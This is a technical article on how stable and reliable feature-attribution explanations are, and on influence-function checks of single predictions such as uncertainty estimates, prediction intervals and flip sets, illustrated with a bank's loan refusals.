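Explanations often change even when nothing relevant has, but only some of the variation is an error. The explanation of a refused loan can change because the explainer drew a new random sample, because the application changed slightly, because the auditor switched methods or settings, or because the bank retrained its model.

| What changes | How to measure the effect | Is the variation an error? |
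|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random sample | Rerun it with new seeds | Yes |
| The input, slightly | Compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input | Only if the model behaves the same way near both inputs |
| The method or its settings | Count the top features that two explanations share | Usually not, because the methods answer different questions |
| The model, through retraining | Count how often two features swap places | Not if each explanation is right about its own model |

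### The explainer's own sampling

LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can give different scores. This variation is all error, because the quantity they estimate doesn't depend on the random seed. Using four times as many samples roughly halves the typical error. Fixing the seed makes every run give the same scores but doesn't reduce the error.

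*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation for a random forest that predicts from US census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Patel explained the same 120 predictions several times with different seeds and used the typical change between runs as a noise floor. Age's share of the total attribution changed by a median of 0.09 percentage points with KernelSHAP and 0.44 with LIME. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. KernelSHAP also used far more computation, with 1,500 sets of features and 40 background people for each, while LIME used 5,000 altered copies.

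With enough samples, LIME would give the same linear surrogate every time, but in this experiment the surrogate would still fit the model poorly. Its median local R² was 0.545, so it accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the model's output near a typical person. For a fifth of the explanations, R² was below 0.5.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They run the explainer many times and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. For two features with distributions p and q, they measure the separation as

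d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance d between two features' score distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features is separated by at least a chosen threshold. For example, suppose LIME's scores average 5.67 for high debt and 4.67 for the missed payment, and both follow bell curves. If their standard deviation is 0.5, d is 0.81. If it is 1, d is 0.55, which is too low to accept the order at a threshold of 0.7.

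Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. For random forests, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while LIME's was at least as large as SHAP's in 0% to 36%. But k can be low even when the explainer isn't noisy. If two features contribute equally, the correct result is a tie, and no amount of sampling will separate them.

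### Small changes to the input

Yeh and colleagues measure sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance. Conti and colleagues describe later measures that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the model's internal activations, or its output. Dividing by the change in activations or output allows for models that treat two similar inputs very differently.

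An explanation can be correct to change a lot even when the output stays the same. The bank that scores applicants by the lower of two ratings gives a score of 50 to applicants with ratings of (50, 51) and (51, 50). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all 50 points to the first rating for the first applicant and to the second rating for the second. This is right in the sense that only the lower rating can change the score if it moves slightly. Shapley values give each rating 25 points for both applicants, which is more stable but doesn't show this difference. An auditor who sees an explanation change sharply between similar inputs should therefore query the model near both inputs, or compute the infidelity at each, before concluding that the explanation method is at fault.

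In the main experiment, Patel kept the random forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin, a change that many data engineers would consider harmless. The bins had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. The last two columns show the median change in age's score as a multiple of each explainer's noise floor.

| Age bins | Predicted class changed | KernelSHAP | LIME |
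|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's changes reflected a real difference in the model's input. Patel proves that explaining the model with binned ages is the same as explaining the original model for a person with the binned age, against a background of people with binned ages. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 counts as 29, so the model receives a different age and age's attribution ought to change.

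A change in age's SHAP score counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between repeated runs, which are tiny for KernelSHAP. By this measure, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change while their predicted class stayed the same. With ten bins of equal width, 52% of people passed the threshold, although the median change was 0.0012, about a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. The order of the features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation with the original order of at least 0.979 in every condition, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same. Binning of this kind would therefore matter more to someone who reads the sizes of the scores than to someone who reads only a list of the main reasons.

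LIME's low multiples don't show that it is more robust. Patel used the same random sample before and after binning, but different samples to measure the noise floor. A multiple below 1 means only that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not distinguish the effect of binning from chance. The methods also differ by design, since KernelSHAP must divide any change in the output among the features, while LIME's surrogate can absorb it in its constant term.

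### Different methods and settings

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared. They said two methods disagreed if they named different top features, ranked the top features differently or gave them opposite signs.

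Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose LIME's top three reasons for a refusal are debt, missed payments and income, while SHAP's are missed payments, debt and length of credit history. Their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is zero. Other measures also require the signs to match, or compare how the two methods order a set of features the user chooses.

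Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across all types of model and data. They showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

One interviewee saw two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against refusal. The interviewee thought the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. The interviewee was judging whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful to the model. In a faulty model, bankruptcy might really count against refusal, and the second explanation would then be the more useful one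 because it would reveal the fault.

Much of this disagreement is not an error. As the scorecard showed, a gradient and a Shapley value can differ and both be correct, because they measure different things. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, reach the same conclusion for models that predict where drilling will find oil or gas. They scored each feature on necessity (how often changing it changes the prediction) and sufficiency (how often giving its value to other cases produces the prediction). Features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher did not always score higher on either measure.

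When two methods are supposed to compute the same quantity, disagreement between them reveals an error. For example, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP should give the same values for the same tree model if they use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way. Any remaining difference comes from KernelSHAP's sampling or from a bug.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree. This can't help an auditor examining an existing model. Agreement also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's results showed. A simpler precaution is to choose the method and settings before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most convenient explanation.

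### Retraining the model

Suppose the bank's data record each applicant's debt twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the two entries are always equal. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same prediction for every applicant, so no test on real applications can tell them apart. But they rank the two features in opposite orders. As in Janzing and colleagues' example, let debt be 0 for half of past borrowers and 1 for the other half. An applicant with (1, 1) then gets these marginal Shapley values:

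| Model | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1/2 | 0 |
| f = x₂ | 0 | 1/2 |

Both explanations are correct. Changing only x₁ would change the first model's output but not the second's. The random seed alone may determine which model the bank ends up with.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested which kinds of randomness in training affect attributions most. They trained groups of 100 neural networks. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They then compared attributions between networks that made the same prediction for the same input. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally led to the least overlap among the top features. On images, the effects of the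 three kinds of randomness differed less.

Varying the starting weights also tended to produce fewer networks with nearly the best accuracy, but those networks often disagreed more in their predictions. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions differ.

Which models count as "equally good" depends on the chosen reference model and tolerance. Banerjee and colleagues include every model whose test error is within a set tolerance of the reference model's. An auditor could use the deployed model as the reference, whereas *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* uses the best model found. Out of 85 models, it keeps those with an error within 15% of the lowest, which leaves 16 for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality.

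SHAP gave two of these models different top features in 10% of comparisons for house prices and 12% for wine. If such differences are real, each model should respond more strongly than the other when its own top feature shifts by a fixed amount. This failed in 76% of the differing cases for house prices and 66% for wine. Chance alone would give about 75%, because each model would pass half the time and both would pass only a quarter of the time. So most of these differences, unlike those between f = x₁ and f = x₂, did not match how the models responded. The SHAP values may still be correct, but they are a poor guide to how the models differ.

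With LIME, the top features differed in only 3% of comparisons for house prices and under 1% for wine. One feature may really dominate in all these models, or LIME's linear approximations may hide differences between them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### The Attribution Impossibility

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, generalized the problem with x₁ and x₂ into a theorem. It applies to collinear features, which are features that are strongly correlated with one another. They consider three properties that a ranking of features could have:

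- **Faithful:** if a model attributes more to one feature than to another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Full:** the ranking has no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a collinear group, training can produce a model that attributes more to the first and another that attributes more to the second. No ranking can then have all three properties. The proof takes four steps:

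1. Take two collinear features, j and k. By assumption, some model f attributes more to j, and another model f′ attributes more to k.
2. A full ranking must put one of them higher. Suppose it is j.
3. A stable ranking must also put j higher for f′.
4. A faithful ranking must put k higher for f′, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts k higher instead, the same argument applies with f. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof by computer.

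The proof is short because the assumption does most of the work, and correlation alone does not guarantee that the assumption holds in practice. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' attributions across retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the share of models that put the two features in the less common order is

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

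where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when the features matter equally on average, 16% when Δ equals σ, and about 2% when Δ is twice σ.

Caraker and colleagues' results show that the flip rate depends on both how correlated two features are and how similar they are in importance. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, had a flip rate of 2%. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, they found three correlated pairs of features, none of them unstable.

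A survey of 77 public datasets measured how common the problem is. For each dataset, 20 boosted-tree models were trained with different seeds, and the features were ranked by their average absolute SHAP value. In 71 datasets (92%), at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 (68%), at least one such pair also had a flip rate above 10%. Correlated pairs with flip rates that high appeared in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

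The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, which may be two unimportant features near the bottom of the ranking, so it doesn't measure how often the most important feature changed. Caraker and colleagues call it a lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every pair just over the threshold. But the figure could also be too high. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% would appear to exceed 10% about 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with many features has many pairs for which this could happen.

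Retraining seems to change explanations much more than the explainer's sampling does. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the tumour data, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When they kept one network and reran KernelSHAP 20 times with new background samples, only 11% did. Some of the 87% probably comes from changes in the data used to compute the explanations. For boosted trees, keeping the test set fixed lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

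### What the theorem means for a single prediction

The theorem and survey mainly concern importance averaged over a whole dataset. The short proof also works for a single applicant if two of the possible models rank the features in opposite orders for that applicant, as f = x₁ and f = x₂ do for the applicant above. But the proof doesn't show how often models disagree in this way.

Caraker and colleagues argue that if a ranking over the whole dataset is unstable, rankings for single predictions are at least as unstable on average. They reason that averaging over people reduces noise, provided the model's randomness is approximately independent of the choice of person. They also assume that averaging doesn't change the gap in importance between two features, which is often false. Suppose debt always matters more than income for half of applicants, and the reverse is always true for the other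 half, by the same amount. The averages over the dataset are then almost tied, so a tiny change in the model can reverse their order even though no individual applicant's ranking changes.

Their more direct evidence comes from a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 retrained models the bank used. This shows that the problem can affect individual notices. The rate for real applicants could be much lower, as the LendingClub result suggests, because the simulation deliberately included several similar features.

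An auditor can check a particular case by retraining the model several times and explaining the same application each time. If the top reason keeps changing, the order of the reasons depends more on the training run than on the applicant.

### Does an average still explain the deployed model?

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up the full ranking. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds and averages their absolute SHAP values. Features that matter equally move towards a tie, while real differences become clearer because the noise shrinks. To get the flip rate down to 5%, the number of models must be about

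M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

If the gap is half its standard deviation, averaging 11 models is enough. For the two measures of tumour size, the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so about 120 models are needed. Averaging 25 models lowered that pair's flip rate only from 45% to 30%. Averaging 50 lowered it to zero, but this is weak evidence because only 50 models were trained, so every average of 50 would use the same ones.

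Averaging the explanations over an equal mix of f = x₁ and f = x₂ gives each of the two debt entries 1/4. This is a sensible description of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it is wrong about the model the bank used to refuse the applicant. If that model is f = x₁, correcting an error in the applicant's x₂ will not change the score, even though the averaged explanation gives x₂ half of the credit.

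Caraker and colleagues accept that averaging discards information about the particular model. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. They also suggest that lenders use averages in refusal notices, for example by naming income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons. This is riskier than they imply, because if the deployed model uses only income, the notice would name a reason that played no part in the decision. Although the two are correlated, an applicant could pay off debt without earning more, which would not change that model's decision.

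A bank could avoid the conflict by also deploying the average of its models. Shapley values are linear, so if every model is explained with the same baseline, the average of their Shapley values equals the Shapley values of their average prediction. The explanation would then be faithful to the deployed system and would change less with retraining. The bank would have to run every model for each applicant. It would also have to average the signed values, because averaging absolute values breaks this equality.

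If the bank keeps a single model, it can report how much the explanation varies among equally good models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes several ways to do this for importance over a whole dataset. Model class reliance gives a feature's lowest and highest importance across the set of good models, and Rashomon importance distributions estimate how its importance is spread between those extremes. Either is more informative than an average with a margin of error, which could lead readers to think that most models give x₁ about 1/4 even if every model gives it either 0 or 1/2. For the refused applicant, the bank could report that its model gives x₁ a score of 1/2, while equally accurate models give it anything from 0 to 1/2.

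## Which reliability checks can these methods supply for a single prediction?

Influence functions can estimate how much a single prediction would change with different training data, what range the true outcome is likely to fall in, and how few past records the bank would have to delete to reverse the prediction. These checks can reveal predictions that rest on few or noisy records, but not errors that run through all the data. There is much less evidence that feature attributions can show whether a prediction is right.

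### The density and local fit criteria

The density and local fit criteria date from 1992, when Leonard, Kramer and Ungar described a neural network that computes its own reliability. Schulam and Saria use density to mean that the training data includes examples similar to the input, and local fit to mean that the model makes small errors on those examples.

A prediction can meet one criterion and fail the other. If the bank has lent to 1,000 people very similar to the applicant and half of them defaulted unpredictably, the data are dense but the local fit is poor. The fit can also be good where the data are sparse, as when the bank has lent to only one such person and the model predicts that person's outcome perfectly.

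Both criteria depend on what counts as similar. The simplest measure is the distance between two inputs, but this doesn't take the model into account. Two applicants who differ only in their postcode can be far apart by this measure, even if the model ignores postcodes and so makes the same prediction for both. Schulam and Saria therefore measure similarity with the model's gradients. Two inputs are similar if the same changes to the parameters would move both predictions.

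### Resampling uncertainty estimation

Schulam and Saria's method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), approximates the bootstrap, a standard way to measure how much a result depends on the particular sample. The bootstrap draws many new datasets from the original one, each of the same size and with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. It then retrains the model on each dataset and measures how much the predictions vary. RUE replaces the retraining with influence functions:

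1. Compute the loss gradient of every training example and the Hessian of the total loss. Add damping to the Hessian, and multiply each gradient by its inverse.
2. Draw random weights w, where wᵢ is the number of times example i appears in a resampled dataset.
3. Shift the parameters to θ* = θ̂ − H̃⁻¹ Σ (wᵢ − 1) ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), where H̃ is the damped Hessian.
4. Make the prediction again with θ*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and compute the variance of the predictions.

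For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model predicts the mean, 4. The Hessian of the total loss is 8, four times the Hessian of the average loss used earlier. If a resample is 2, 3, 10 and 10, it drops the 1 and counts the 10 twice. Dropping the 1 subtracts its gradient, 6, and the extra 10 adds its gradient, −12. The shifted parameter is therefore 4 − (−6 − 12)/8 = 6.25, which is exactly the mean of the resample. In a neural network the shift is only approximate, because the curvature changes with the data.

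We can also calculate the variance without drawing any samples. To a first approximation, each extra copy of example i moves the prediction by a fixed amount aᵢ, which is its influence on the prediction. In a large dataset the weights have a variance of about 1 and are almost uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction is about Σ aᵢ², the sum of the squared influences. By the chain rule, the loss gradient of an example is rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ, θ̂), where rᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared error, rᵢ is twice the training error. Substituting this gives Schulam and Saria's formula:

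variance ≈ Σ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = [∇f(x, θ̂)ᵀ H̃⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ, θ̂)]²

The variance accounts for local fit through rᵢ², so large errors on similar training examples raise it. It accounts for density through the inverse Hessian inside k, because more data increase the curvature, which lowers k. For example, if a group has its own parameter and m past records with a typical error of e, the variance is e²/m.

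The four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. Their squared errors are 9, 4, 1 and 36, so the estimated variance of the mean is 50/16 = 3.125. The 10 accounts for 72% of this. Without it, the mean is 2 and the variance falls to 2/9, or about 0.22. An auditor can use the same breakdown to see which past loans make an applicant's score uncertain.

### The Laplace approximation and empty groups

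Schulam and Saria compare RUE with the Laplace approximation, which treats the parameters as following a bell curve around θ̂ that is wide where the loss is flat. The variance of a prediction is then

∇f(x, θ̂)ᵀ H̃⁻¹ ∇f(x, θ̂)

This formula doesn't include training errors, so it reflects density but not local fit. For the four numbers, it gives 1/8 = 0.125. Deleting the 10 raises the result to 1/6 ≈ 0.17 because fewer data remain, even though the remaining numbers agree much better.

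RUE has the opposite weakness. Suppose the bank's model predicts a separate average for each of four groups of borrowers, and we use a damping of 1. Schulam and Saria's rule would also give this value, since they choose the damping so that no direction has a curvature below 1.

| Past records in the applicant's group | RUE variance | Laplace variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.47 | 0.11 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
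| One record | 0 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

RUE correctly separates the first two groups, which the Laplace approximation does not distinguish. But its uncertainty estimate is zero for the last two, where predictions are least trustworthy. One of these groups has a single record, which the model fits exactly, so the error is zero. The other is empty, so no resample contains a record from it. RUE therefore satisfies the density criterion only when there are at least a few similar records and the model makes some errors on them. By the same formula, a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly would have a RUE variance near zero for every prediction.

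### How well does RUE detect errors?

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard regression datasets, including ones on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. They split each dataset into training and test data twenty times and trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on each split. For the larger datasets they used only about 600 training examples, because they consider uncertainty scores most useful when data are scarce.

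A prediction counted as wrong if its error exceeded a tolerance, which ranged from strict to lenient. The evaluation used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

For most datasets and tolerances, RUE had a higher AUC than each of three alternatives. These were the Laplace approximation, an estimate of how many training inputs lie nearby, and a version of RUE that takes one gradient step on the resampled data instead of using the Hessian. RUE detected errors well at every tolerance on the energy efficiency data, but every method had an AUC below 0.56 on the power plant data. Before relying on the scores for a new model, an auditor should check that they are informative on cases with known outcomes.

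In a second test, Schulam and Saria turned each score into a predictive distribution by adding the average noise in the training data. They measured the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a method gives the true outcomes a higher probability. RUE beat the Laplace approximation on all eight datasets, but it was only slightly better than the version without the Hessian, and slightly worse on the yacht data.

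Deep ensembles, which average several networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, did better than RUE on all eight datasets. The gap was small for house prices (2.39 against 2.54) and large for yachts (1.18 against 3.02). Schulam and Saria took the ensemble figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. RUE's practical advantage is that an auditor can apply it to a finished model, given its parameters and training data.

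### What resampling leaves out

Resampling cannot reveal an error that every resample shares. If someone had recorded each of the four numbers 5 too high, the model would predict 9 instead of 4, but the variance would still be 3.125. Similarly, a bank's records contain no repayment outcomes for the people it refused, and resampling those records cannot supply them. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) explains that this limit is hard to avoid because, although we can estimate a prediction's variance from the data, its bias is the distance from the best possible prediction, which we don't know.

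RUE also leaves out the randomness of training, which may matter more than the choice of data. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) trained networks on many resampled datasets, with many random seeds for each, and split the disagreement between the networks into parts due to the data and to the seeds.

| Task | Data part as a share of the seed part |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 11% |
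| ImageNet photographs | 30% |
| News articles | 37% |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 66% |

Jain and Bates also used influence functions to approximate the effect of resampling on a small network trained on handwritten digits. The uncertainty estimates were about a tenth the size of those from dropout applied at prediction time. The two were correlated, so influence functions may still rank predictions usefully even when the estimates are far too small. They suspect the estimates were small because all of them start from one trained model.

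Errors in the Hessian add to these problems. Schulam and Saria could compute the Hessian exactly because their network, with 10 inputs and 50 hidden units, had only 601 parameters. They left approximations for larger networks to future work. The retraining experiments showed that influence estimates for deep networks can differ greatly from the effect of retraining from scratch, and RUE uses thousands of such estimates at once.

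### Local ensembles

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, designed a check for the case that RUE misses. They argue that RUE and the Laplace approximation both become unstable when the Hessian has nearly flat directions, because they divide by a curvature near zero. Their check tests whether a prediction changes when the parameters move in a flat direction. Such a move does not raise the training loss, so if it changes the prediction, the training data do not determine that prediction.

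Their score is the length of the part of the prediction's gradient that lies in the flat directions:

E(x) = ‖Uᵀ ∇f(x, θ̂)‖

The columns of U are the flat directions. In practice, it is easier to find the most curved directions and remove them from the gradient. An auditor can reuse the curved directions for every later prediction. In the example with four groups, the score is 0 for the first three groups and 1 for the fourth, which has no records.

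Madras and colleagues compared the score with the disagreement among 20 networks trained with different seeds and found correlations of 0.50, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.87 on four tabular datasets. The score therefore provides some of the information a deep ensemble would, without the extra training.

A harder test used photographs of celebrities. In one version, every man in the training data wore glasses and no woman did, so the network could learn to recognize either men or glasses. Half of the test photographs broke this pattern, and the network misclassified 98% of those. The table shows the AUC of different scores for detecting the photographs that broke the pattern. Madras and colleagues tried two versions of their score, one using the gradient of the prediction and the other using the gradient of the loss for the most favourable label.

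| Label and linked attribute | Network's own lack of confidence | Score from loss | Score from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Male, hat | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attractive, glasses | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Neither version was reliable. The one that worked best for "male" was worse than chance for "attractive", and the loss version barely improved on the network's own confidence. One likely reason is that the alternative solution, a network that uses faces instead of glasses, is far from the trained parameters. A local ensemble contains only small changes to the existing network, and Madras and colleagues do not consider it a full replacement for training several networks.

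### Noisy records or missing ones?

Nodet and George's estimator, HeC3, is close to RUE but corrects each training error by dividing it by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. For linear regression, this gives the error the model would have made on that example if it had been trained without it.

Suppose a group's only record is 2, and training includes a small penalty of 0.1θ². The model then predicts 1.82 for the group, with an error of 0.18 and a leverage of 0.91. Dividing the error by one minus the leverage, or 0.09, gives 2. This is the error of a model trained without the record, which would predict 0. RUE's formula gives a variance of 0.03, while HeC3 gives 3.3. HeC3 would still give a variance of zero for a group with no records.

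Nodet and George pair HeC3 with a second estimator, Ho, which assumes that the data are equally noisy everywhere. If a prediction's HeC3 variance is much higher than its Ho variance, it probably depends on unusually noisy records. They tested this on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They gave one kind of image random labels and removed another kind from the training data. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho identified test images of the noisy kind with AUCs of 0.97 for digits and 0.99 for clothing. It also predicted which errors the network would correct after further training on clean labels, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.94.

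Images of the missing kind were harder to identify. HeC3 alone had AUCs of 0.79 for digits and 0.68 for clothing, and Ho did about equally well. The ratio could help a bank decide whether to correct old records or to pass a case to a person because there are too few similar cases.

Nodet and George also applied both estimators to larger networks, with EK-FAC in place of the full Hessian. They measured how well each method identified misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs:

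| Method | AUC, ResNet | AUC, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| HeC3, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Ho, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HeC3, last layer only | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ho, last layer only | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The estimators took minutes to compute, while the transformer ensemble took hours. With all layers included, Ho and HeC3 did about equally well, so local fit added almost nothing. These results are encouraging for checks of this kind on modern networks, but the photographs came from the same source as the training data, which is an easier setting than a change in the population of applicants.

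### Prediction intervals

A variance says how much a prediction might move, but not how far it might be from the truth. Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, use leave-one-out effects to build an interval that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. For each training example, they estimate the model that would result without it. They record that model's prediction for the new case and its error on the example left out. For the four numbers:

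| Number left out | New prediction | Error on that number | Prediction minus error | Prediction plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 2 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 3 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | −6 | 10 |

The ends of the interval are values picked by rank from the last two columns. For a target of 80%, the interval runs from the lowest lower value to the highest upper value, −6 to 10. For a target of 60%, dropping the most extreme value at each end gives 1 to 9. The errors make the interval wide enough on average, while the changes in the prediction make it wider for cases that depend heavily on individual records.

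Influence functions approximate the leave-one-out models without retraining. Alaa and van der Schaar add second-order terms that partly correct for the change in curvature. In the example of deleting the 10, these terms change the estimated shift from −1.5 to −1.875, closer to the true shift of −2.

Alaa and van der Schaar prove that if the target is 1 − α, the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − 2α, so a target of 90% guarantees at least 80%. The proof assumes infinitely many correction terms, but they used only two. On four regression datasets with a target of 90%, their intervals contained the true value in 94% to 100% of cases, while those from deep ensembles did so in 0% to 24%. They note that ensembles measure only how much predictions vary between models, not the noise in the outcomes. Their method has to process every training example, which limits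 it to fairly small networks and datasets.

*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) builds intervals by adding an example instead of removing one. For each possible outcome of a new case, full conformal prediction adds the case to the training data with that outcome, retrains the model, and keeps the outcome if the model's error on the case is not unusually large compared with its errors on the other examples.

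For instance, adding a 14 to the four numbers moves the mean to 6. The 14 is then 8 away from the mean, farther than any other number, so an 80% interval excludes it. Adding a 9 instead moves the mean to 5. The 9 is 4 away from the mean, closer than the 10, so the interval includes it. Testing other values in the same way gives an interval of −6 to 10 again.

Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every possible outcome, which is infeasible for a neural network, so Tailor and colleagues train once and estimate each retrained model with influence functions. On standard regression benchmarks, their intervals were often narrower than those from split conformal prediction, which sets aside some data instead of training on it. Exact full conformal prediction guarantees its coverage even if the model is badly wrong, as long as the new case comes from the same population as the training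 data. The approximation lacks this guarantee, though it reached its target coverage in most of their tests.

All these guarantees are averages over many cases, so an interval method with 90% coverage can still fail for most self-employed applicants. Barber and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example about blood pressure.

### Flip sets

An applicant may care more about whether the decision could easily have gone the other way than about the uncertainty in their score. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. Their basic algorithm estimates each example's influence on the predicted probability, then adds up the effects, largest first, until they would move the probability across the decision threshold. A better version re-estimates the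 influences after each pass and looks for a smaller set within the set already found.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a score above 3.5, and the applicant's score is 4, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Deleting the 10 would lower the score by an estimated 1.5, to an estimated 2.5. The flip set is therefore that one record, and if it is a typing error, the applicant has a strong case against the refusal.

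With a threshold of 2.2, the basic algorithm would find no flip set, because deleting any number other than the 10 raises the mean. But actually deleting the 10 lowers the score to 2 and flips the decision, so a failed search doesn't prove that a decision is robust.

Yang and colleagues tested the better algorithm on five text classification tasks, with logistic regression and a penalty on large parameters. The table shows the results for three tasks, with each text represented by its word counts:

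| Task | Predictions with a flip set found | Predictions that flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweets | 99% | 91% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 78% | 78% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% |

The sets of training examples whose removal would change a prediction averaged 134 to 569 examples, depending on the task, but many contained only tens. One model labelled a positive film review as negative, and removing a single training review would have changed the label. The two reviews shared words such as "sex" and "drugs" but little else, which gives a reason to contest the prediction.

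Predictions close to the threshold tend to have small flip sets, because their scores take less to push across it. But Yang and colleagues also found some confident predictions with small flip sets. They did not test whether predictions with small flip sets are wrong more often, and they acknowledge that one prediction may have several different flip sets. An auditor can use a flip set as a list of records to check, but has less reason to treat its size as a measure of reliability.

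*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) changes the labels of training examples instead of deleting them, which matches the case where a bank has recorded a repaid loan as a default. On loan default data, the method found a set of examples to relabel for 61% of applicants, and retraining with the new labels flipped the prediction for 49%. The sets often made up less than 2% of the training data. When the researchers added random errors to up to 30% of the labels, the sets became clearly smaller while test accuracy hardly changed. Small sets across many applicants might therefore indicate bad records that a bank's accuracy figures don't reveal.

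They also gave each loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy people with tag X as defaulters. These relabelled records made up an average of 60% of the flip set for misclassified applicants with tag X, compared with 23% for those with tag Y.

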